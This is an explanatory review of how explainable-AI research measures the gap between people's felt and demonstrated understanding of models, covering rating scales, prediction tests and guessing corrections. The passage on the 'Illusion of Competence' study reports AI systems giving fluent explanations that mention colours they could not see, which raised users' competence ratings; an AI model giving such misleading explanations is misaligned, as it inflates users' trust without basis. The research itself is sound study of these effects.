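# Measuring how well people's sense of understanding an AI model matches what they understand

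## What is the gap between feeling and having an understanding of an AI model?

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops ways to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Researchers often judge an explanation by asking people who saw it how well they now understand the model, and the ratings tend to be high. When researchers then ask the same people to predict what the model will do with another case, many get it wrong. The gap between feeling and having an understanding of a model is the mismatch between those two results. Researchers have several ways of measuring it, most of them borrowed from psychology.

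Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed people a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red marked the details that raised the estimate, and blue marked those that lowered it. The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding at 4.75 on average, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant grasping how much each detail matters relative to the others. They then answered eight questions about what the model would estimate for particular applicants, and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but a good deal less than a rating above the middle of the scale suggests.

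The colours in that table are a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The parts can be words, pixels, points in time or, as here, facts about a borrower. Designers often draw the scores as a heatmap laid over the input. The loan study used a popular method called SHAP, which takes from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players. The arithmetic starts from 32%, the share of loans in the data that went bad, and gives each detail of an applicant a number of percentage points up or down:

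estimate for this applicant = 32% + the points for each of the applicant's details.

For one applicant, having three or more dependents took off 7 points. The same detail may count for more or less for another applicant because details interact inside the model, and a single coloured row doesn't show this. Someone who reads all 16 rows correctly has explanations of 16 individual decisions, but still has to work out the general pattern on their own.

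### The model, the topic and one's own results

When people talk about understanding in the context of AI, they may mean understanding the model, the topic it is helping them with, or their own results when they work with it. Studies mix these up, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Someone who asks a chatbot why most coasts have two high tides a day may come away satisfied but wrong about tides. That mistake is about tides rather than the AI model, and a video could also have caused it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experimental study, examines this kind of error, in which learners think they have understood a topic when they have not. AI may make it more common. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists and others overestimate their understanding, lists as a possible cause people's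 belief that they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could readily supply.

Understanding a model is easily confused with understanding the topic it is used for. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who take their personal troubles to chatbots, cites the loan study's finding that people felt they understood a model but predicted its behavior badly. It then argues that chatbot users will feel their own problems have become clear when they have not. That may well be true, but the loan study is weak support for it, because its participants answered questions about a model and were not tested on what they knew about lending or their own lives.

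How well people perform with an AI's help doesn't necessarily show how well they understand it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed three experiments in which people received deliberately wrong explanations while they classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles. Performance suffered, but each experiment scored the person and the AI working together. The wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI without changing what they knew about it. Good performance is no better a sign of understanding. In another study they describe, people often did well on images even though the heatmaps pointed to the wrong places, probably because they could recognise the pictures unaided.

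A person can also estimate their own assisted score, correctly or not, without any idea of how the assistant works. A loan officer might know lending thoroughly, make better decisions with the model than without it, and judge that improvement correctly, yet be unable to predict the model's output for the next applicant. Only the ability to make that prediction counts as understanding the model, and the gap is between having this ability and feeling that one has it.

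### What a person says and what a person can show

Self-assessed understanding is how well a person says they understand a model. They can report it by rating a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm", giving their confidence in an answer, or predicting their score on a test. Demonstrated understanding is what they can show about the model on a test, which usually asks them to predict its outputs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of user studies, calls the two subjective and objective understanding.

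In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that understanding is an ability rather than an experience, which is why a test of understanding should count for more than the feeling of it. A person who understands something can draw correct inferences about it, above all about what would happen if things were different. They can show this by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. Ylikoski accepts that having the right mental picture may make this ability possible, but argues that we can judge the picture only by what the person can do with it.

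The feeling of understanding is distinct from understanding. Ylikoski calls it the sense of understanding and treats it as a fallible indicator. People sometimes feel they understand when they do not, and sometimes understand without any particular feeling.

The psychologist Frank Keil proposes that the feeling of understanding signals when people know enough and can stop looking. Nobody could act if they had to understand everything completely first, so a rough signal is better than none. But the feeling can come too early. A lender who believes they have worked out the loan model's rule has no reason to check another twenty cases, which might have shown that the rule was wrong.

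A test score is still not the same as understanding. Baer and colleagues, who also take an abilities view, treat correct prediction as evidence of understanding but say that no single ability fully captures it. A gap between a person's rating of their understanding and their test score can therefore come from the test as well as from the person. For example, the questions may have been too hard or covered cases that the person never claimed to understand.

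### Accurate in level, accurate in ordering

How accurately people judge their overall performance has surprisingly little to do with how well they can tell which of their answers are right. *Calibration Research* (Bol and Hacker, 2012) gives the example of a student who expects to get 85% of a test right and does. But suppose the student felt surest about the answers that turned out wrong and doubted the ones that turned out right. The student couldn't tell which parts of the material they knew, so the accurate total would be of little use in deciding what to revise.

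In the opposite case, another student expects 95, 90 and 85 on three chapters and scores 65, 60 and 55. This student ranks the chapters correctly but is 30 points too optimistic about each.

Level is usually measured by the bias score, the average self-assessment minus the average performance on the same scale. It is zero for the student who expected 85% and +30 for the one who ranked the chapters. Accuracy in ordering is usually called relative accuracy. Researchers often express it as gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and would be 1 for the ranked chapters. The loan study's averages, 4.75 out of 7 for rated understanding and 2.66 out of 8 for correct answers, do not yield a bias score because they are on different scales. Bol and Hacker define calibration as the degree of fit between a person's judgment and their performance. That definition applies equally well to level and ordering,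 so writers need to specify which one they mean.

The two kinds of accuracy help people who work with a model in different ways. A lender with a good sense of level knows that they can predict the model about three times in eight, and will not rely on their predictions. A lender with a good sense of ordering might know that they can predict its decisions for applicants with a bad credit record but not for the self-employed, so they know which cases to study further or pass to a colleague. Bol and Hacker report that research on readers has found little or no relation between the two kinds of accuracy. This may or may not hold for people judging how well they understand AI models, and a study that measures only level cannot show whether it does.

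### Where the methods come from

Two lines of psychological research supply most of the tools. The older tools for measuring ordering come from research on metacomprehension, people's monitoring of their own comprehension, which psychologists have studied mainly in readers. In the standard experiment, a person reads several short texts, rates how well they understood each one, and then takes a test on each. The experimenter checks whether the texts the person rated higher are the ones on which they scored higher. They tend to be, but only slightly. Dunlosky and Lipko (2007), in *Metacomprehension*, reviewed two decades of such studies and found that people's accuracy was quite poor. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval on metacomprehension* puts the typical mean gamma correlation between ratings and scores at about 0.25 to 0.27, where 0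 would mean no relationship.

The other line of research began with Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. In the procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. The ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, and they found it stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Chromik and colleagues point out that the illusion affects almost everyone, unlike the better-known Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people of low competence overrate their performance.

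Both methods need changes before they can be applied to AI models. Readers in a metacomprehension study have the whole text, whereas a person looking at a heatmap has only an approximate account of the model, which may be wrong. They could understand that account perfectly, be rightly confident that they did, and still mispredict what the model does.

Baer and colleagues tested how much the correctness of an explanation affects people's ability to predict an AI. They simulated an AI that classified graphs of a quantity over time, so they knew exactly which stretch of each graph decided the outcome. They showed 200 people highlighted stretches that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted the AI less well at 70% and 55% than at 100%. But even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Faulty explanations therefore account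 for part of people's failure to predict the AI, but much of it remains when the explanation is correct.

The answer key is also different for an AI model. An expert can explain how a zipper works in a paragraph. There may be no such paragraph for a large model, but running the model gives the correct answer to any question about what it outputs. Chromik and colleagues made use of this by showing participants their own predictions next to the model's estimates, at the stage where Rozenblit and Keil's participants read the expert's account.

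### How often researchers have compared the two

Studies of explanations have seldom measured both how well people think they understand a model and how well they actually do. Rong and colleagues searched five years of papers from leading conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction, and kept the 97 that tested explainable models or explanation methods on people. They classified 22 papers as measuring subjective understanding of the model and 25 as measuring objective understanding. Of the 38 papers that measured either, only the nine that measured both could compare what people said with what they could do. Thirteen relied on self-report alone. A separate category contains eight papers, two of them also among the 38, that asked whether people understood the explanation itself rather than the model.

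| Measured in the 97 papers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Self-assessed understanding only | 13 |
| Demonstrated understanding only | 16 |
| Both | 9 |
| Neither | 59 |

Among papers that compared explanations with no explanations, Rong and colleagues list eight in which explanations raised subjective understanding and three in which they did not. For objective understanding, they list eight papers with gains and seven with no clear gain or a loss. Four papers appear in both of the objective groups because their results depended on the type of explanation, the data or the test. These counts suggest that explanations raise people's sense of understanding more reliably than their objective understanding, but they don't show how big the gap is, because they ignore the size of the effects and the number of participants.

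An explanation can also improve people's understanding without making them feel that they understand more. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, one of the nine that measured both, people who could see the inner workings of the algorithm did better on the tests, but their ratings of their own understanding did not rise significantly. Judged by the ratings alone, the explanation would have seemed useless. Rong and colleagues recommend measuring both in every study, since several papers found the two only weakly related.

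In the experiment with the highlighted graphs, Baer and colleagues tested whether participants who rated their understanding higher also predicted better. They found a correlation only in the group that saw fully correct explanations. This was an exploratory analysis with about fifty people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest correlation in the other three. If the pattern holds, though, people's ratings reflect their understanding only when the explanation is faithful to the model, which people who depend on explanations outside a laboratory usually cannot check.

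## What do people's ratings of their own understanding measure?

Researchers commonly use five forms of question to ask people how well they understand a model. The form determines whether the answer can be compared with a test score.

| Form | Example | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One statement | "I understand how the model works", rated from 1 to 5 | See whether people who rate higher also score higher |
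| Several statements, averaged | Six statements about predicting the system, rated from 1 to 7 | The same, with less noise from any one wording |
| Described points | 4 means grasping how much each detail matters relative to the others | Test whether the person has the ability described |
| Predicted score | "I will get six of the eight questions right" | Subtract the actual score |
| Confidence in each answer | "I am 80% sure" | Subtract the share of right answers from the average confidence, and check whether surer answers are right more often |

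Agreement ratings and test scores are in different units, so, as with the averages in the loan study, we can't use them to calculate a bias score. Someone who marks 4 out of 5 isn't claiming to predict 80% of the model's outputs, and a finer scale doesn't solve the problem. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schulz and colleagues had people use a slider from 1 to 100 to rate how well they could predict a mathematical function. The question didn't tie the rating to a share of correct predictions, so a 70 can't be read as a claim to be right 70% of the time.

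Ratings are easier to compare with test scores when each point on the scale has a description. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, a person who chose 4 claimed to grasp the relative weight of each detail, which a researcher could check by asking them to rank the details. The study's eight questions asked for the model's estimates instead, so its ratings and scores still concern somewhat different abilities.

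Predicted scores and percentage confidence use the same unit as the test, but each has a drawback. To predict a score, people have to guess how hard the questions will be, so they may misjudge the test rather than the model. People rate their confidence in one answer at a time, and they can be rightly sure about an obvious case without feeling they understand the model as a whole.

Studies of explanations mostly ask people to rate how much they agree with statements. According to Schuff and colleagues, research teams typically write these statements for a single study and never validate them. Schuff and colleagues also object to using only one statement, because researchers then have nothing to check it against. With several, researchers can at least see whether people's answers are consistent with each other.

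### Satisfaction and awareness scales

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The paper defines satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system, so the scale measures self-assessed understanding despite its name. The team drafted nine statements, and 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers marked each one as essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it. It was the only statement where agreeing counted against the explanation. Agreeing with any of the other eight raises the score, so a person who tends to agree with whatever they read will look satisfied.

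*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a user study, gives a version of the eight statements for a trained model. Only the first, "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works", is about the person's own understanding. In the other seven, people judge whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed enough, complete and useful, and whether they show how to use the model, how accurate it is and when to trust it. The average therefore mostly reflects people's opinion of the explanations. Some of these opinions are hard for a novice to form, since judging whether an explanation is complete requires some idea of what it might have left out.

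Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and the way phones find directions. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The bad versions were sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors. So the scale probably picks up blatant faults, but the volunteers took no test, so the study doesn't show whether the more satisfied ones understood more.

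The Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale is broader. It covers users' experience of how far a system enables them to perceive, understand and predict its information processing, according to *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans* by Schrills, Sieger and colleagues. These three parts come from research on situation awareness, which deals with how well operators keep track of what a complex system is doing. The scale has six statements, two for each part. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a nine-statement version with people who had played a cooperative card game with a computer partner or worked with a chatbot.

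SIPA scores can vary widely. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people rated a robot that used two different eye displays, and the average score was 4.9 with one and 3.42 with the other. This is good evidence that people felt better able to follow the robot with the first display, but the scale doesn't measure whether they could have predicted what it would do next.

### Feeling able to predict a system

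The newest of these scales is the closest in content to a test of prediction. It measures what Schuff and colleagues call perceived system predictability, which is people's sense that they can tell in advance what a system will do. Before writing the scale's statements, they asked 20 crowdworkers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned predicting it without being asked about prediction.

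People can feel unable to predict a system because they have seen too little of it or because it behaves inconsistently. The scale covers both reasons, which Schuff and colleagues call epistemic and aleatory. Aleatory uncertainty can remain even when someone knows exactly how a system works, as with the roll of a die. Two of the scale's six statements deal with the epistemic side, such as "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves". Two deal with the aleatory side, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior", and two deal with predictability overall. The score is the average of the six.

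The team chose the statements from a pool of 60 with the help of six experts and 25 crowdworkers. Some crowdworkers said they felt neutral about a statement but had picked 5 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is the middle. The researchers then labeled all seven points, from "strongly disagree" through "neither agree nor disagree" to "strongly agree". Without such labels, an average slightly above the middle may come from people who had no opinion.

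In the first study, 200 people saw examples from an invented classifier that sorted coloured shapes into A and B. Because the classifier sorted shapes, people could not rely on prior ideas about the right answer. The five sets of examples differed in size and in how often the classifier's outputs contradicted each other. Each person predicted the output for three shapes and then rated twelve candidate statements, from which the team chose the final six.

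People answered the six very consistently. The usual measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha, which for k statements of similar spread, with an average correlation of r between them, is

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With six statements and an average correlation of 0.804, Cronbach's alpha is 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. The scores for the epistemic, aleatory and overall parts also correlated at about 0.9, so people hardly distinguished them. Schuff and colleagues therefore recommend using the single average. A high alpha shows that the statements measure the same thing, but it can't show that the thing is understanding. Statements that nearly repeat one another will always produce a high alpha.

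The five sets of examples provide better evidence, since they accounted for a quarter of the variation in ratings. People who saw plenty of consistent examples rated the classifier about two points higher than those who saw the most erratic one. Ratings were also half a point higher when a mixed set had twice as many examples, but that difference could have been chance.

### When the ratings and the predictions came apart

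The second study used a working program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for their words. It made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive because it didn't handle the contraction. Another 200 people, in eight groups of 25, each saw 20 reviews with the program's classifications, half of which were wrong. They predicted how it would classify new sentences, then filled in the predictability scale, SIPA, a trust questionnaire and a measure of how much they enjoy thinking.

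Six groups worked with the plain program. Each saw either no explanation, a heatmap over the words, or a bar chart of the same importance scores, and half of the six also had a box where they could try their own sentences. Because the program was so simple, the heatmaps and bar charts showed exactly what drove its decisions. Two more groups saw no explanations and worked with a version that had a medium or high level of random noise added to its word scores.

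The heatmaps and bar charts carried the same information, but people who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable, by about 0.3 points after adjusting for their other answers, and did not predict it significantly better. The difference in ratings appeared only among people who hadn't tried out sentences of their own. It is unclear whether heatmaps raised the ratings or bar charts lowered them, since neither differed reliably from no explanation in the main comparison. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people underestimate values shown as bars.

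Noise, by contrast, lowered the share of correct predictions by roughly 15 percentage points but did not change the ratings. Even someone who understood the noisy program perfectly would have predicted it less well, because part of its behaviour was random. But they would have noticed the randomness and rated the program as less predictable. The examples included two sentences that appeared twice, so people had a chance to notice that the program was inconsistent.

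People noticed inconsistency in the shape classifier but missed it here. Schuff and colleagues suggest that everyone has an opinion on whether a review is positive, and that people mistook this opinion for knowledge of the program. I find that plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and the two studies also differed in how much inconsistency people saw.

### How a rating can predict correctness without correlating with it

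Schuff and colleagues report that the scale predicts how many answers people get right, but the prediction appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for trust, SIPA, the type of explanation, the noise level and several other variables. The plain correlation between the scale and the number of correct answers was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Trust seems to matter most. People who rated the program as predictable also tended to trust it, with a correlation of 0.558, and people who trusted it more predicted it worse. This fits the design, because the program was wrong on half of the test sentences, and anyone who trusted it to read a review correctly would mispredict those. People who rated the program as highly predictable tended to have both some real sense of its habits, which improved their predictions, and unwarranted trust in it, which worsened them, and the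 two effects roughly cancelled out. Among people with equal trust, those who rated the program as more predictable predicted it somewhat better.

The 0.05 is the relevant figure for a researcher who has only the ratings. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted graphs, ratings and predictions were related only among people whose explanations were fully correct. Half of the people here saw faithful explanations, and there was still no link across the whole group. The adjusted result deserves a second study before anyone relies on it, partly because predictability ratings correlated with SIPA scores at 0.856, which makes it hard to say what is left of one after adjusting for the other. SIPA scores had no detectable relation to correct predictions.

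### Other things that move a rating

People judge their understanding against some idea of what there is to understand, and that idea can change between one rating and the next. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 43 people without technical training, 31 in groups and 12 alone, about an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 after reading a newspaper-style article, and again after working through printed explanations and solving four tasks.

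Twenty of the 43 people gave the same rating both times, 12 went up and 11 went down, so the average barely changed. Yet people said in the interviews that they understood the system better. One, who chose 4 both times, explained that the second "good" was "much more informed now than the first superficial one". Schmude and colleagues call this calibrating understanding. As people learned how much there was to know, the same rating came to represent a better understanding.

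If that is right, people can learn without their ratings rising, and a fall in ratings after they try to explain something may partly reflect a higher standard. The evidence is thin, though. The participants took no test before the explanations, so the evidence that they improved is largely self-reported. Three of the four tasks required them only to find a fact in the sheets, such as whether a job-seeker can appeal. Individual ratings also matched task results only loosely. One person who rated their understanding at 5 both times solved two of the four tasks, while another whose rating dropped from 5 to 4 solved all four.

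Effort can also lower people's ratings of their own understanding. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students in classes built around active problem-solving learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less. The researchers thought the students took the strain of the work as a sign that they weren't learning. People may likewise underrate their understanding when an explanation takes effort to work through.

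An explanation can also make a model look better, whether or not it helps people understand the model. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Illusion of Competence*, using AI systems that answer questions about pictures. The systems sometimes received a picture in black and white, while the 160 participants always saw it in colour and didn't know about the switch. The researchers chose questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture but incorrectly with the black-and-white one. Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the system's written explanations.

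The explanations could have revealed the defect, but some mentioned colours that the system could not see, such as a large yellow cylinder in a grey image. For these wrong answers, people who saw explanations gave higher ratings for overall competence and for every ability listed. With one of the systems, the rating for competence rose from 1.68 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, and the rating for recognising colours rose from 1.69 to 1.93. These ratings are still low, so people did notice that something was wrong. The higher colour ratings were unjustified, though the systems could still see shapes, so the rise for shapes may have been deserved.

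The participants in that study rated the system, not their own understanding. The distinction matters here because the scales mix the two. A person who agrees that "The system behaves in a predictable manner", or that the explanations show how accurate a model is, is partly rating the system, and a fluent explanation can raise that rating without teaching them anything.

### Explanations that explain nothing

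One way to check people's ratings is to give some of them an empty explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) did this with 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start drawing US Social Security, the state pension. After each practice case, one group read an explanation with a usable reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. A second group read a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group got the correct ages without any explanation.

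On ten new cases, people who had read usable reasons were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. People given usable reasons were clearly more accurate than those given placebic ones. They also earned more bonus money for accuracy than the group without explanations, but their average error was not significantly lower than that group's.

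The two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, and Shymanski and colleagues conclude from this that surveys alone can't show whether an explanation works. The survey's wording limits that conclusion, because the satisfaction score averaged ratings of three statements, including "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent that teaches them little. A separate set of statements, for example that the explanations helped them understand the scenarios better, came much closer to measuring self-assessed understanding. The two groups' ratings of those statements did not differ significantly, but the data couldn't establish that they were equal either.

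Scores on those statements were also related to performance. People who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (the correlation between rating and error was −0.32), while satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error. This doesn't clearly favour the more specific wording, because people filled in the survey after the test had shown them their error on every case, so they may have credited the explanations for a result they already knew. They were also learning when to claim a pension, so the study provides little evidence about how people rate their understanding of an AI model.

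### A study with only a rating

The largest gains in perceived understanding may now come from AI-written explanations of other models, because they are easy to produce and read well. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts and heatmaps that show how models reach their predictions, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Each of 128 people saw all seven twice, once with the text and once without, and each time rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

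People's average rating of their own understanding was 3.61 without the text and 3.96 with it. Ratings rose in all seven cases, and rose most among people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier round with 63 other people and an older model had similar results. Trust in the predictions rose by 0.26, and nearly all of that increase was associated with the increase in perceived understanding.

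It is well established that these texts make people say they understand more. Truss and colleagues call their measure "perceived understanding" and acknowledge that they did not objectively measure people's mental models. Participants did not have to predict any outputs, so the gain of 0.35 in their ratings is equally compatible with better, unchanged or worse predictions. The link to trust has the same limit, because it connects two ratings that the same people gave on the same pages.

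A text could raise people's ratings without improving their understanding by making the model sound good. The researchers had instructed the AI to include relevant accuracy improvements, so the text about circuit boards ended by reporting that heatmaps had raised human inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which doesn't explain how the model works. Ratings of understanding also rose most for this text, by 0.53. That may be a coincidence, because the texts differed in many ways, but a few questions about what the model would do with another board would have helped to settle it.

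## How can understanding be tested by asking people to predict the model?

Asking people what a model would do with a new case tests whether they can simulate it, meaning work out its output themselves. The term simulatability originally described models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used it for a model that a person can take in all at once. Given an input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A formula that meets this standard with five terms would fail it with five thousand. Size matters more than type, so a small neural network may be easier to follow than a huge decision tree (a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction).

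People may be able to predict what a large model does even though nobody can work through it by hand. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks for testing this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to produce a different one. A person's simulation accuracy is the share of their predictions that match the model's outputs. Some researchers doubt that predicting a model correctly amounts to understanding it, but predictions can be marked right or wrong, unlike people's ratings of their own understanding.

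### A question of each kind

For *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a neural network to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A forward question about one of these sentences would show "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" and ask which label the network gives. The correct answer is "positive" because the network labelled it positive, even though many readers would call the review negative.

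In their counterfactual question, people saw that sentence with its positive label, then the edited version "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". They had to predict the edited sentence's label, which was also positive. One of the explanations gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which both stayed in the edited sentence. The only notable negative weight was on "sucks", which the edit replaced with a word of similar meaning. A person could infer from this that the label would stay the same. Three of six responses were right before people saw explanations, and five of six were right afterwards.

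Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people to edit an input so that the model's output changes. Hase and Bansal instead gave participants an edit and asked them to predict its effect, which is easier to test on many people. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) returned to the original task in *Rules or Weights?*. Participants saw six attributes of a wine or a mushroom and had to change the AI's output by moving the slider for one attribute as little as possible. This is harder to get right by luck than a choice between two labels, because the person has to know which attribute matters and roughly how far to move it.

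Both tasks work best when the model chooses from a few possible outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect it to say that starfish swim, and if it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user even though the answer about dolphins was correct. But if the chatbot is summarising a news story about the Olympic opening ceremony, nobody can predict its exact words, so researchers can at most ask people to predict whether the summary will mention the ceremony.

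### Building the test

People can learn a good deal about a model from examples alone, so a test needs a baseline, a measure of how well people predict without explanations. Hase and Bansal's forward test had four steps:

1. People studied 16 examples with the correct label and the model's output.
2. They predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the 16 examples, this time with explanations.
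4. They predicted the output for the same new inputs again.

The new inputs have to differ from the examples, or people could answer from memory. In the first round of forward questions, people were already right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Without this baseline, a researcher might have credited the explanations with the full 20-point difference, so Hase and Bansal counted only the change between the two rounds.

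Some of that change may come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised the design because everyone answered the same questions twice, always with the explanations second. Hase and Bansal's study had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so it couldn't measure how much people improve just by trying again. Colin and colleagues gave each person only one version of the test and compared groups. This takes more participants, because people differ in ability, but it removes the practice effect.

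They also added a control group that received a fake explanation, a heatmap that marked whatever in a picture tends to catch the eye and had no connection to the model. If this group had done better than the baseline group, the improvement would have come from looking more closely at the pictures rather than from learning about the model.

### Showing or hiding the explanation

Researchers have to decide whether people can see an explanation of the case they are predicting. In the loan study, someone who could see an applicant's SHAP points during the test could get the model's prediction by adding them to 32%, without knowing how the model would treat anyone else. If the explanation is hidden, people have to rely on what they learned from earlier cases.

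In *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 335 online participants predicted how an AI would classify wines, patches of forest or people's incomes from five attributes. One group trained without explanations, a second saw a bar for the importance of each attribute, and a third saw bars that also showed which of the two labels each attribute favoured. In each of two sessions, everyone then answered 18 questions with their group's explanation visible and 18 with it hidden.

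When the third group could see the bars, their answers fitted a single strategy of adding up the bars and picking the side with the larger total. When the bars were hidden, between 32% and 65% of the group, depending on the data, still seemed to add up the bars from memory. The rest seemed to go by a few attributes they thought mattered. Rawshan and colleagues inferred these strategies by fitting a model of human reasoning to the answers, so the strategies are a best guess at what people were doing.

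People who had trained with explanations predicted better than those who had not, even when nobody could see any explanations, so they had learned something about the AI that carried over to new cases. Predictions made with the bars visible don't provide this evidence. In a simulation that used the fitted strategies, simulated people who could see the bars predicted as well after one training example as after thirteen, which suggests that they mostly read the answer off the bars.

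A drawback of hiding the explanation is that the test then also measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned, a problem Colin and colleagues addressed by letting people look back at the training examples during the test. In the wine and mushroom study, Rawshan and colleagues found that people predicted significantly worse when they had to recall a decision tree than when they could read it, but hiding a set of weights did not have this effect. Hiding explanations may therefore favour those that are easiest to remember. This makes sense when testing for a lender who has to notice an odd decision unaided, but less so for one who always has the explanation on screen.

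### Typical and borderline cases

Suppose a model rejects every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and a lender believes that the limit is 60%. The lender will predict correctly for applicants with debts of 10% or 90%, and incorrectly for one with debts of 50%. The lender's score could therefore range from zero to full marks, depending on how many of the test cases fall between 40% and 60%.

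Typical cases show how often a person would be right in everyday use, while borderline cases are better at exposing a mistaken belief about the rule. A test can include both, as long as the researcher reports the results separately, because a single average would depend on the proportion of each.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how much the choice of questions affects how well people predict a model. They showed 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to versions changed in one of seven ways. Before seeing any explanation, people were right 82% of the time when the change was one of degree, such as from "all birds" to "some birds", but only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption, for example by giving France a president instead of a king.

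A score of 36% is worse than tossing a coin. People probably scored this low because they expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer, and some of them said they made their predictions this way. The type of question changed accuracy by as much as 46 percentage points, far more than the explanations did.

### Correcting for guessing

A test score means little until we know what someone could get without understanding the model. The usual correction is

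corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

where chance is the accuracy that a person could reach by guessing. A corrected score of 0 means that the person did no better than guessing, and 1 means that they got everything right. If a model has two equally common outputs, chance is 50%, and someone who predicts 70% of them correctly has a corrected score of 0.4. The loan study's average of 2.66 right out of 8, with 1.86 expected from guessing, gives 0.13.

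It is harder to choose the score to expect from chance when one output is more common than the other. The table shows how three people who know nothing about individual applicants would score on average if a model approved 80 or 50 of the 100 loans in a test.

| How the person answers | Model approves 80 | Model approves 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Answers "approve" at random 80% of the time | 68% | 50% |
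| Always answers "approve" | 80% | 50% |

A person who gets 84% right on the unbalanced test has a corrected score of 0.68 if chance is set at 50%, but only 0.2 if it is set at 80%, the score from always answering "approve". The second figure is fairer, since noticing that most applicants get a loan takes little understanding of the model. Another solution is to calculate accuracy separately for approved and rejected applicants and average the two. Someone who always answers "approve" then gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%.

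The researcher can also balance the test itself, as Colin et al. and Hase and Bansal did. But people who learned from the examples that one output is more common will then be wrong more often, through no fault of their own. Hase and Bansal told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it.

Even on a balanced test, a person can do well by knowing the topic rather than the model. The film-review network labelled about 81% of reviews correctly, so someone who judged every review correctly and ignored the network would match it about 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by using equal numbers of reviews that the network had labelled correctly and incorrectly, with positive and negative reviews balanced in each group. On this test, knowing the correct label gives a score of only 50%.

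In contrast, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test with texts chosen so that every method was between 80% and 90% accurate. A careful reader could have scored that well without using the explanations.

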